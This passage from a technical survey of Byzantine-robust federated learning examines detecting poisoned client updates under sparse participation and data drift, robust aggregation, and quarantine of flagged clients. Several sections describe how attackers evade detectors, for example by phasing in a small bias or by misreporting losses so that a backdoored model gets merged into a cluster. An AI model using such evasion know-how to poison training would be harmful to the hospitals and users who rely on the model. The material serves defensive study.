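updates from that client, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate, $1-\beta$ is the chance of catching an attacker, and the $z$ values are cut-offs of the normal distribution. With a false-positive rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, the squared sum is 7.85. The server therefore needs eight updates if the bias is as large as the random variation, and 32 if it is half as large.

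A client with a 5% chance of taking part in each round appears 2.5 times in 50 rounds on average. Only about 0.3% of clients appear at least eight times, which the server needs to judge them. FedMAST's test of each client over time needs five appearances, so it could judge about 10%. Waiting longer helps, but a client takes 160 rounds on average to supply eight updates, and its data may well drift in the meantime.

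These figures are optimistic because the theorem assumes that the detector knows which direction the attacker is pushing in. The test also looks only for a persistent shift, so a hospital would fail it too if a new scanner moved its updates as far in the same direction.

The theorem assumes that every client is equally likely to be online. In practice, some phones charge on Wi-Fi every night and others once every two weeks. The server gathers evidence most slowly about clients that are rarely online, so it takes longest to judge them, even if they are honest.

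### Comparing several models

Behfar and Mortier propose comparing models instead of individual histories. Their system, Multi-Model Rotation, works as follows.

1. The server keeps several copies of the model. In each round it assigns each copy to a different random group of the available clients, with some overlap between groups.
2. Each group trains its copy, and the server aggregates the groups' updates separately.
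3. The server measures the distance between the copies' parameters, and how much their losses differ on a set of its own test prompts.
4. If one copy moves away from the others, the server traces the clients that trained it, using the overlaps to narrow the list. It can then isolate those clients, give them less weight or restore an earlier model.

The reasoning is that attackers won't fall evenly into the groups, so they will push some copies further than others. If two copies start from the same parameters, their expected squared distance after one round is

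$$\frac{2\eta^2}{n}\Bigl(p(1-p)\lVert b\rVert^2 + p\,V_m + (1-p)\,V_h\Bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of clients per copy, $\eta$ the step size and $p$ the malicious share, while $V_m$ and $V_h$ are the variances of malicious and honest updates. If both variances are 1, the bias has length 2 and 5% of clients are malicious, the expression in brackets rises from 1 to 1.19. The attack increases the expected squared distance by 19%.

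Honest drift can have the same effect. If 5% of honest clients have a new scanner that shifts their updates by 2, the squared distance also rises by 19%. Because $p(1-p)$ falls to zero once every client has changed, the method should tolerate a shift that reaches every client at once, but it may raise an alarm if clients change at different times.

A fall in participation also increases the distance between the copies. If the number of clients per copy drops from 20 to 5, the expected squared distance quadruples even without an attack. Behfar and Mortier allow for this by setting the threshold at the current round's mean distance plus a multiple of the standard deviation. But three copies give only three distances, so a multiple above 1.41 would never trigger an alarm, just as a high norm threshold can fail with five clients.

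The test used 100 simulated clients that fine-tuned a small language model, with participation rates of 20%, 50% and 100%. Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious case as more suspicious than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With three copies, the method's AUC against a backdoor was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. The AUC of Flanders, a detector that analyses sequences of updates, settled at about 0.55 to 0.6. This is reasonable evidence that comparing models can work where histories are short.

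The method did much worse against attackers who gradually introduced a small bias, with an AUC of 0.3 to 0.45. Results were also inconsistent in a harder test with 20% participation and five malicious clients. With three copies, the server quarantined models in one of three runs under the gradual attack and isolated nothing under the backdoor or an attack that enlarged updates. The honest clients' data never changed, so the experiments don't show how often drift would cause a false alarm.

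Splitting the participants also makes the small-round problem worse. If 20 clients are online and three copies get about seven each, the probability that attackers form a majority in a given group is 0.16% in the earlier example, compared with about 1 in 100 million for the undivided round. An alarm also casts suspicion on everyone in the group at first, including six honest clients if only one of the seven is an attacker.

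### When different clients come online

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedEve*, use the term "period drift" for the gap between a round's participants and the whole population. They define it as the expected squared distance between the participants' average gradient and the average over all clients:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S_t}\left[\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{k\in S_t}\nabla F_k(w) - \nabla f(w)\Bigr\rVert^2\right].$$

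Here $S_t$ is the set of participants, $F_k$ is client $k$'s loss and $f$ is the average loss. Despite the name, it isn't data drift, because it can occur when every client's data stay the same.

Suppose half of 1,000 phones have a gradient of +1 and the other half −1, so the overall average is 0. For ten phones chosen at random, the expected squared distance between their average and the overall average is about 0.1, and this sampling error shrinks as more phones take part. Larger rounds don't remove the difference caused by which phones are available. If only the +1 phones are online during the day, the squared distance in a daytime round is 1 however many take part.

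The number of participating phones commonly changes over the day because phones train only when they are idle, charging and on free Wi-Fi, which mostly happens at night. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that local time depends on longitude, so the hour of training also determines which part of the world supplies the data.

Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *Applied Federated Learning*, measured the daily cycle in Google's phone keyboard. They trained a model to predict whether people would tap a suggested search, intending to use phones in the United States and Canada. Many phones were available at night in North America. Far fewer were available during the day, and many of those were in and around India, where phones often came set to American English. Some of the others were probably older phones whose batteries needed charging during the day. The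 model's average loss rose by day and fell at night.

A detector that monitored only the average loss would register drift every morning as the participating phones changed, and a threshold learned from night-time updates might flag the daytime phones as outliers. *Diurnal or Nocturnal?* reports that a gradual blend between daytime and night-time populations matches real systems better than a sudden switch. A detector could therefore confuse the morning transition with gradual data drift or with an attacker phasing in poisoned updates.

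The cycle also makes training harder. *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Eichner, Koren and colleagues, 2019) studies a day divided into blocks, each with its own data distribution. It proves that no method that learns a single model from gradients in this order can guarantee an error below the order of $B/K$ after $K$ days, where $B$ limits the size of the model's parameters. More examples per day don't improve this bound. If the examples arrived in random order, the error would shrink as $B/\sqrt{T}$ with the number of training steps $T$. For a keyboard model trained for 1.2 million steps over four days, the daily cycle makes the guarantee about 270 times worse, ignoring constants.

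One solution is to give each time block its own model. The server runs one continuous training process, but it builds the daytime model by averaging only the parameters from daytime steps, and builds the nighttime model the same way from nighttime steps. On average, this restores the guarantee that holds when data is randomly ordered, without assuming anything about how similar the two populations are.

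A detector can likewise compare scores within groups of similar participants. Suppose night-time phones normally have a suspicion score of 1 and daytime phones a score of 2. If the mix changes from 80% night-time phones in one round to 80% daytime phones in the next, the average score rises from 1.2 to 1.8, although neither group has changed. If the server gives the two groups fixed equal weights, the average stays at 1.5. Real drift or an attack would change the scores within a group.

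Separate baselines require more data, because dividing the day into six blocks leaves each baseline with about a sixth of the updates, or fewer in the quiet hours. The server also has to know which group a client belongs to. In the system Yang and colleagues describe, phones uploaded their updates anonymously, so the server could have compared one time of day with another but couldn't have followed individual phones.

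### Waiting for a larger round

The simplest protection against a malicious majority is to skip rounds with too few participants. Maric and Abbas tried a minimum of eight participants per round with 200 clients, 30 of them malicious, and a participation rate of 3%. The spikes in error disappeared, but training slowed because about three quarters of rounds fall short of the minimum. At least half the participants would still be malicious in about 1% of the rounds that meet it.

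In another simulation, the server saved updates from small rounds until it had at least eight, then combined them. This restored most of the lost speed. If the server leaves the model unchanged while it waits, the saved updates all start from the same parameters, so they remain comparable.

Both methods assume that the clients that take part are a fair sample. Skipping rounds most harms honest clients that are online only at quiet times. The keyboard system needed at least 80 phones to start a round, and 80% of them had to report within two minutes. Yang and colleagues found that very few rounds finished around midday, so phones available only then had little influence on the model. Saving updates would let such clients contribute, though they would have to wait longer.

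### Sampling enough clients

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many clients the server should sample per round. Let $\beta$ be the malicious share of all clients, $T$ the number of rounds and $\epsilon$ the accepted risk that attackers ever make up half or more of a round. It is enough to sample

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\epsilon)}{D} \right\rceil + 2 \quad\text{clients, where}\quad D = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{4\beta(1-\beta)} .$$

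With 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, 500 rounds and an accepted risk of 1%, the formula gives a minimum of 26 clients. This is conservative, since an exact calculation shows that 15 clients would be enough. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so longer training needs few extra clients.

Larger samples also reduce the error that attackers can cause. For 1,000 clients with 20% malicious, the formula gives a sample size of 57. At about 186 sampled clients, the error guarantee reaches the best possible order, and sampling more helps little. In an experiment on handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30.

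The calculation requires a known upper limit on the number of attackers and uniform sampling from all clients. The server can't sample uniformly if half the clients are offline all day. It would need a separate limit for the clients available at each hour, and attackers could make up a larger share of the clients online at a quiet hour than of all clients.

The protection also affects honest clients with unusual data. With 26 participants, Allouah and colleagues set the aggregation rule to withstand 11 attackers, although an average round would contain two or three. Preparing for that many makes the rule suppress more honest minority updates, as the analysis of overestimated attackers showed. Allouah and colleagues warn that such filtering may discard minority perspectives. A client that is seldom online and has rare data may have its updates filtered out the few times it takes part.

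### Limiting how far one round can move the model

Malinovsky and colleagues accept that attackers will sometimes have a majority and limit the harm they can do when that happens. In most rounds, each client computes the gradients of the current and previous models on the same examples and sends the difference instead of a full gradient. The server scales down any difference larger than a set limit, aggregates the results and adds them to its running estimate of the overall gradient.

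The limit on the change each client can send is proportional to how far the model has just moved, because if the loss is smooth, an honest client's gradient can't change much when the model moves only a little. Suppose the server's estimate is 2, the model has moved by 0.1, and an honest gradient can change by at most 0.1. If the limit is set at 0.2, the server reduces an attacker's change of 15 to 0.2. Even if every participant is malicious, the median of these limited changes can move the estimate only to between 1.8 and 2.2.

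The server occasionally replaces its estimate in a larger round, in which clients compute gradients on all their data. These rounds must include enough clients to keep the share of attackers within the aggregation rule's limit. With ten attackers and a rule that tolerates 40%, a round needs at least 25 clients. The proof also assumes uniform sampling, a known upper limit on the malicious share and a known bound on how quickly gradients change. Malinovsky and colleagues leave other participation patterns to future work.

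This method converged to the correct solution in the simulation where attackers pull the model back to its starting point. However, every client had access to the same dataset, so the test had no heterogeneity.

The method can be slow to learn from honest drift. Suppose a client's loss is $\frac12(w-a)^2$, and new equipment changes its best parameter $a$. Its gradient is $w-a$, so the difference between its gradients at two models does not depend on $a$. The client's new data therefore have no effect in ordinary rounds. In more complex models the differences depend on the data, but the method still takes in the full change only in the large rounds. A client that is rarely online may miss many of these.

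For neural networks, Malinovsky and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which the server limits how far each client's update can depart from the previous aggregate. New data can then have an effect in any round, but the limit reduces the influence of an honest client whose data have changed greatly, just as it reduces an attacker's.

### Keeping absent clients in the count

In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026), the server stores every client's latest momentum, a running average of its gradients. In each round, it applies a robust aggregation rule to the new momentum of clients that took part and the stored momentum of those that didn't. If 20% of all clients are malicious, 20% of the vectors come from malicious clients, however few clients take part.

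Client $i$'s stored momentum changes as follows:

$$m_i^t = (1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} + \begin{cases}\alpha\,\nabla f_i(x^{t-1}) & \text{if it takes part,}\\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't,}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the participation rate and $\alpha$ controls how strongly a new gradient counts. Old information therefore fades with every missed round. If $p = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the stored momentum shrinks by 5% per round, and after 20 missed rounds about 36% of it remains.

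Otsuka and colleagues tested the method, DeMoA, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and a participation rate of 10%. With this setup, attackers outnumber honest participants in about 7% of rounds. Two standard methods collapsed in the first pass through the data, even with robust aggregation. A version of Malinovsky and colleagues' clipping did not collapse, but it was less accurate than DeMoA. DeMoA had the highest accuracy in most settings but performed poorly with some aggregation rules.

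The theoretical guarantee covers far fewer attackers than the experiments do. With Otsuka and colleagues' illustrative constants, it holds at 10% participation only if fewer than about 1 in 540 clients are malicious. Only the experiments therefore support the method when 20% of clients are malicious. The proof also assumes that every client takes part in the first round and is equally likely to take part in each later one.

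The participation rate $p$ that the server assumes matters for clients that are seldom online. If a client's gradient stays constant and it takes part at a true rate $r$, its stored momentum averages $r/p$ times that gradient. A phone that appears in 1% of rounds when the server expects 10% therefore has, on average, a tenth of the usual momentum. When the server takes a median across clients, the phone's value is close to zero, as if its data required almost no change to the model.

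Stored momentum can also be out of date. If a hospital replaces its scanner and then goes offline for 20 rounds, the server keeps using momentum computed from the old scanner's images.

DeMoA needs no additional communication, but it needs a lot of memory. For a million phones and a model with a million parameters of four bytes each, the server would need to store 4 terabytes. It would also need to identify each returning phone and access its individual momentum, which rules out anonymous uploads and ordinary secure aggregation.

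## Responding to suspicion without excluding honest clients

When a detector flags a client, the server must still choose a response, and most flagged clients may be honest. In the earlier invented example, 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Even if it catches 95% of the attackers, it flags 19 attackers and 49 honest clients, so 72% of flagged clients are honest.

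Drift makes this worse. Suppose the data has changed for a fifth of the honest clients, and the detector flags 40% of those clients and 5% of the other honest clients. It then flags about 118 honest clients along with the 19 attackers, so about 86% of flagged clients are honest. Excluding every flagged client would remove 40% of the clients from which the model could learn about the change.

### When exclusion costs less than keeping a client

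Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged client is malicious, $H$ the harm from keeping a malicious client, and $B$ the loss from excluding an honest one. Keeping the client has an expected cost of $pH$, and excluding it has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. Exclusion is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H} .$$

If a malicious client does five times as much harm as an honest one does good, the threshold is 17%. In the example without drift, $p$ is 28%, so the server should exclude flagged clients. With drift, $p$ falls to 14%, and it should keep them.

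The results in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) allow rough estimates of both losses, $B$ and $H$, on real medical data. The study used heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer survival data from six regions and skin images from six centres. Malkani trained simple models with a given client honest, absent or malicious. The performance gap between honest and absent gives $B$, and the gap between absent and malicious gives $H$. The table applies the rule to some of the largest clients, using an average that weights all clients equally. Losses are in points on each dataset's performance measure.

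| Suspected client | $B$ | $H$ | Exclude if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland, heart disease | 8.2 | 7.2 | 53% |
| Hungary, heart disease | 12.8 | 3.0 | 81% |
| Northeast, breast cancer | 3.8 | 18.8 | 17% |
| Largest centre, skin images | 10.6 | 8.5 | 55% |

A flag that is right 28% of the time would justify excluding Northeast but no other client. If the server already uses the coordinate-wise median, a flag on Northeast would have to be right 55% of the time to justify exclusion, because the median limits the attack. Excluding Cleveland would never be worthwhile under the median, because the attacks did no measurable damage beyond the loss of its honest data.

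These thresholds are probably too low in one respect, because Malkani measured $B$ only on the remaining clients, which leaves out the excluded hospital's own patients. In separate tests on those patients, exclusion lowered a hospital's score by up to 34 points on heart disease and 42 on skin images. But the attacks tested were general ones such as flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise. A backdoor could do harm that these scores don't capture, which would raise $H$ and lower the threshold.

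### Who bears the errors

Excluding an honest client does little harm if other clients hold similar data. A client with rare data is more likely to be flagged, and excluding it does more harm because the model then works badly for the people its data describe.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) documented this problem in an experiment where an attacker held photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, and ten honest clients also held photographs of the airline's planes. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. MultiKrum occasionally accepted the honest clients' updates, but only when several of those clients took part in the same round.

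In a second test, one of 90 clients had 588 extra photographs of planes from another airline, WOW, all correctly labelled. Krum kept out the attacker's backdoor, but it also rejected this client, and the final model did poorly on WOW planes. Without a defence, the model did better on WOW planes but also learned the backdoor.

Giving more weight to clients with high losses helps neglected clients, but it also helps attackers, whose corrupted data tend to produce high losses. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested a fairness method that works this way. When 20% of clients had random labels on a handwriting dataset, accuracy on honest clients fell from 80.9% to 63.6% with the fairness method and from 80.4% to 77.3% with ordinary training.

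Ditto's answer is to give each client $k$ a personal model $v_k$ alongside the shared model $w^*$. The client chooses $v_k$ to minimise

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w^*\rVert^2 ,$$

where $F_k$ is its own loss and $\lambda$ controls how closely it follows the shared model. If the loss is $\frac12(v-10)^2$ and the shared parameter is 5, then $\lambda = 1$ gives 7.5 and $\lambda = 0.1$ gives about 9.5. A hospital that the server has wrongly excluded can still adapt the shared model to its new scanner this way.

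With 20% of clients corrupted, Ditto's personal models reached 80.2% accuracy. But when 20% of clients sent enlarged malicious updates, their accuracy was 61.3%, slightly below the 62.0% that clients achieved by training alone. The experiments also assumed that clients could tell whether an attack was strong and choose a suitable $\lambda$. Personal models also don't help other hospitals learn from the excluded one, which matters if they are about to buy the same scanner.

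Later work has tried to build fairness and robustness into the shared model. *FedTilt* (2025) adjusts the weight given to high losses, both across clients and within each client's data. In a toy test with two clients, it kept their accuracies close despite outliers, but noisy data are easier to handle than an attacker. *Fairis* (2026) considers attackers who make a model less fair while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Their updates can pass distance tests, so Fairis weights updates by a fairness score instead.

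Malkani's results also show that robust rules do not always disadvantage small clients, because a client's influence depended on how far its updates lay from the others'. On heart disease, the median cut the influence of the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, to 49% of an equal share. On skin images, it cut the influence of the largest centre to 48% and raised that of the smallest well above an equal share.

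### Clipping and temporary down-weighting

A server can reduce a suspected client's weight instead of choosing between full weight and none. If costs rise in proportion to the weight, one of the two extremes is always at least as good. But near its best point, a model's loss typically rises with the square of the displacement. If a malicious client with weight $w$ costs $Hw^2$ and an honest one costs $B(1-w)^2$, the best weight is

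$$w = \frac{(1-p)B}{pH + (1-p)B} .$$

With $p$ at 14% and $H = 5B$, the weight is 55%. The expected loss is $0.39B$, compared with $0.70B$ for full weight and $0.86B$ for exclusion.

Clipping limits the size of updates without requiring the server to decide whether a client is malicious. If an update is longer than a limit $\tau$, the server shortens it to $\tau$ and keeps its direction. With $\tau = 5$, the scaling attack (30, 40) from the earlier two-parameter example becomes (3, 4), which is the typical honest update. However, clipping leaves the reversed update (−3, −4) unchanged, and it halves an honest client's update if drift gives that update a length of 10.

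The evidence for simple clipping is mixed. In Ditto's handwriting experiments, clipping raised accuracy from 51.7% to 79.5% when 10% of clients sent enlarged malicious updates, but lowered it from 36.4% to 6.1% when 20% did.

Centred clipping limits each update's distance from a running reference point instead of its length. In Malkani's tests without attackers, it stayed within 0.2 points of plain averaging on two datasets and beat it by 2.5 points on heart disease. On every dataset, even the client whose influence it reduced most kept at least 64% of an equal share. But it protected less well in some cases. When Northeast attacked, the damage was 8.7 points, compared with 3.6 for the median.

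Clipping can also cancel a fairness correction. *FUSE* (2026) studies systems in which honest clients multiply their updates by $F^q$, where $F$ is their loss and $q$ sets the strength of the correction. With $q = 1$, a client with a loss of 2 multiplies its update by a factor four times that of a client with a loss of 0.5. Clipping could remove this difference, so FUSE uses a small trusted dataset to analyse the update's direction as well.

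Temporary down-weighting does require flagging a client, but the reduced weight expires. FL-LTD, the loss-based method by Bhaskar and colleagues described earlier, sets a counter to $M$ when it flags a client and lowers the counter by one after each round without a new flag. The client has a reduced weight until the counter reaches zero. If $M = 5$ and the reduced weight is 0.2, the only flagged client among five has 4.8% of the total weight, instead of 20%, for five rounds.

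Among these methods, this one comes closest to tested readmission, but its only experiment was small and included no drift. Some honest clients may also never regain their full weight. If a clinic's loss stays high because its cases are difficult, its counter could reset every round, leaving its weight permanently reduced.

### Mixing each update with its neighbours

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced nearest neighbour mixing. With $n$ clients and at most $f$ attackers, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including the update itself. The server then combines these averages using Krum, the median or another robust rule.

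The five updates from the beginning were −0.10, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and an attack of 15. With $f = 1$, mixing turns each of the four honest updates into 0.015 and the attack into 3.79. The median of the mixed values is 0.015, which is the average of the honest updates. The ordinary median was 0.05 because it does not depend on how far the unusual honest client lay from the others.

The researchers tested mixing on handwritten digits, using very uneven data and 17 clients, four of them malicious. The table shows the lowest accuracy across five attacks, where each run's accuracy is the best it reached during training.

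| Robust rule | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

This is strong evidence that mixing helps when clients differ, although the best of these results is still well below the 98% that training reached without attackers. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$, but that bound can be an improvement only if fewer than one in nine clients are malicious. Almost one in four were malicious here, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement in this case.

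Mixing can also replace an honest client's contribution with an attacker's. Suppose the unusual honest client sends −10 after a large drift, and the attacker sends 5. The attacker's value is now closer to those of the three typical clients, so their averages include it and leave out the −10. The final result is 1.29, while the honest average is −2.46. The median without mixing would have been 0.05, which is closer to the honest average. The server also needs an estimate of $f$, and a high estimate drops more honest neighbours from every average.

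### Correction towards a trusted direction

FLTrust gives no weight to an update at right angles to the server's trusted update. BR-DRAG, the method in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, turns such an update towards the trusted one instead. If $r$ is the update the server computes from its trusted data, it replaces client $k$'s update $\Delta_k$ with

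$$(1-\lambda_k)\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\Delta_k + \lambda_k r, \qquad \lambda_k = c\,\bigl(1-\cos(\Delta_k,r)\bigr),$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the correction. The experiments used $c = 0.5$. With $r = (3, 4)$, the honest drifted update (4, −3) becomes (3.5, 0.5), so it keeps half of its original movement. The reversed update (−3, −4) becomes (3, 4), so the attacker ends up supporting the trusted update.

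In tests on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, 30% of which maliciously reversed their updates, BR-DRAG beat FLTrust by 13.4 and 9.8 percentage points at two levels of heterogeneity. It also continued to learn when 60% of clients were malicious. The formula helps explain this because, with $c = 0.5$, every corrected update moves the model in the trusted direction by at least half the length of $r$, whatever the client sends.

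Attackers can still push the model sideways. An update at 60 degrees to the trusted one keeps sideways movement equal to 65% of the length of $r$, compared with 50% for the honest drifted client. A group of attackers could insert a backdoor this way, and the tests didn't include such an attack. Accuracy also fell when the researchers removed three classes from the trusted data, because the correction then pulled honest clients away from what they had learned about those classes.

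### Separate models for clients that have drifted

None of the tests of these responses changed honest clients' data during training. Experiments on FedDrift, a method by Jothimurugesan and colleagues, did change it, but included no attackers. FedDrift gives different models to clients with different concepts, so the server doesn't have to decide which concept is right.

1. Every client measures the loss of every current model on its new data.
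2. If a client's lowest loss has risen by more than a threshold $\delta$ since the previous step, the client starts a model of its own. Otherwise, it joins the cluster whose model has the lowest loss.
3. The server collects $L_{ij}$, the loss of model $i$ on a sample of cluster $j$'s data, and computes a distance between each pair of clusters,
$$D(i,j) = \max(L_{ij}-L_{ii},\; L_{ji}-L_{jj},\; 0).$$
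4. It merges the two closest clusters if their distance is below $\delta$, averaging their models in proportion to their data. It repeats this until no pair is close enough.
5. Each cluster trains its model with FedAvg.

Suppose $\delta = 0.1$ and two hospitals have each started a model after buying the same scanner. If each model's loss is 0.20 on its own hospital's data and 0.26 on the other's, the distance is 0.06, below $\delta$, so the server merges them. New models may be too poorly trained to pass this test at first, so FedDrift repeats the test at every step.

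FedDrift averaged 93.8% accuracy on handwritten digits when four concepts reached ten clients at different times. The best competing method averaged 83.0%, and an ideal method that knew each client's concept averaged 94.3%. On the satellite images, FedDrift reached 64.8%, about six points above its best competitor. For the 2014 images, it switched Africa to a model it had already created for Oceania, so Africa did not have to train a new model alone.

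FedDrift requires a lot of communication and computation because every client has to receive and test every model. *FIELDING* (Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2024) instead clusters clients using a short summary of each client's data, usually the share of examples with each label. When a client detects drift, it sends a new summary, and the server moves the client to the nearest cluster. After all the moves, the server recalculates the cluster centres. If any centre has shifted by more than a third of the average distance between centres, the server sorts all the clients into new clusters.

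FIELDING ran with up to 5,078 clients and raised final accuracy over a single model by 1.9 to 5.9 percentage points on three real image datasets. In a smaller test with 50 clients, it was 2.5 points more accurate than FedDrift. But comparing label shares can miss concept drift. If a hospital starts to swap two equally common diagnoses, its label shares stay the same. FIELDING can detect such changes from gradients, but this takes much more computation and communication.

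### When attackers form or join a cluster

An attacker alone in a cluster mainly harms its own model. Under FedDrift, the server merges that cluster with an honest one only if each model's reported loss on the other cluster's data is not much higher than its reported loss on its own cluster's data. But the attacker reports both models' losses on its own data, so it could get a harmful model merged by overstating its own model's loss and understating the honest model's. With a backdoored model, the attacker would need to lie less, because the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. FedDrift also sends every model to every client, so an honest client might adopt the backdoored model if it has the lowest loss on that client's data.

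Attackers may be more effective if they join a small cluster. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious, and six honest hospitals have formed a cluster after changing scanners. If all five attackers report losses or label shares that place them in that cluster, they make up 45% of it. Krum would need at least 13 clients to tolerate five attackers, and the cluster has only 11. The hospitals whose data has just drifted would then be less protected than they were in the full group.

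The FIELDING experiments included malicious clients, but these only rearranged the label shares they reported. FIELDING remained more accurate than a single model at every proportion of malicious clients tested. The experiments didn't test poisoned updates, which could also spread between clusters. When FIELDING sorts all clients again, each new cluster starts from an average of its members' old models, some of which may be poisoned.

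A server could limit the danger by using a robust aggregation rule inside each cluster and offering a new model to other clients only after several independent organisations have trained it. Neither paper tests these safeguards, and waiting for several organisations would delay help for the first hospital whose data changes.

### Quarantine, retesting and readmission

A single flag is weak grounds for permanently excluding a client when most flagged clients may be honest. The following procedure is a proposal and has not been tested.

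1. The server stops using the client's updates but stores them, and it continues to send the client the shared model. Otherwise, the client may move further from the others, as flagged clients can in SD-CSFL.
2. It retests the stored updates with evidence that the first detector didn't use, such as newly collected validation data, with results for each class.
3. If the result is unclear, it asks the organisation to explain the change.
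4. It readmits a cleared client with a low weight and raises the weight over several rounds.

Repeating the same test would achieve little, because an honest client whose data have changed will probably fail again for the same reason. The table continues the invented example with a different test, which clears 90% of honest clients and 20% of attackers. Of the clients it does not clear, 80% of the honest ones and 20% of the attackers can then provide convincing evidence.

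| Clients under suspicion | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 118 | 19 |
| After the retest | 12 | 15 |
| After the request for evidence | 2 | 12 |

The procedure readmits about 115 honest clients and 7 attackers. Whether this is better than excluding everyone again depends on $H$ and $B$. Readmitting clients at a low weight reduces the damage the attackers can do while the server continues to monitor them.

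A hospital could show a purchase or installation record for a new scanner, with a date that matches the change in its updates. The manufacturer could confirm the record, which would make it harder to forge. The hospital could also ask an independent radiologist to label some new images, or run the training software on test examples from the server and return the result for the server to check. If several flagged hospitals have the same scanner, the server could compare their updates.

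An installation record can't rule out an attack that began in the same month. Labelled images and a supervised training run give more direct evidence about the data and the software, though a client could behave properly during the check and attack later. Requests for records also favour large organisations. A small clinic may have nobody to answer them, and a phone owner can't reasonably document why their typing has changed.

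Quarantine requires the server to link each update to the client that sent it, which rules out anonymous uploads, and retesting individual updates doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. An attacker may also learn useful information from the shared model during the investigation. The loss to an honest client's patients grows with every round of waiting, so the operator should set a deadline for a decision and let the organisation appeal to someone who can examine the evidence.
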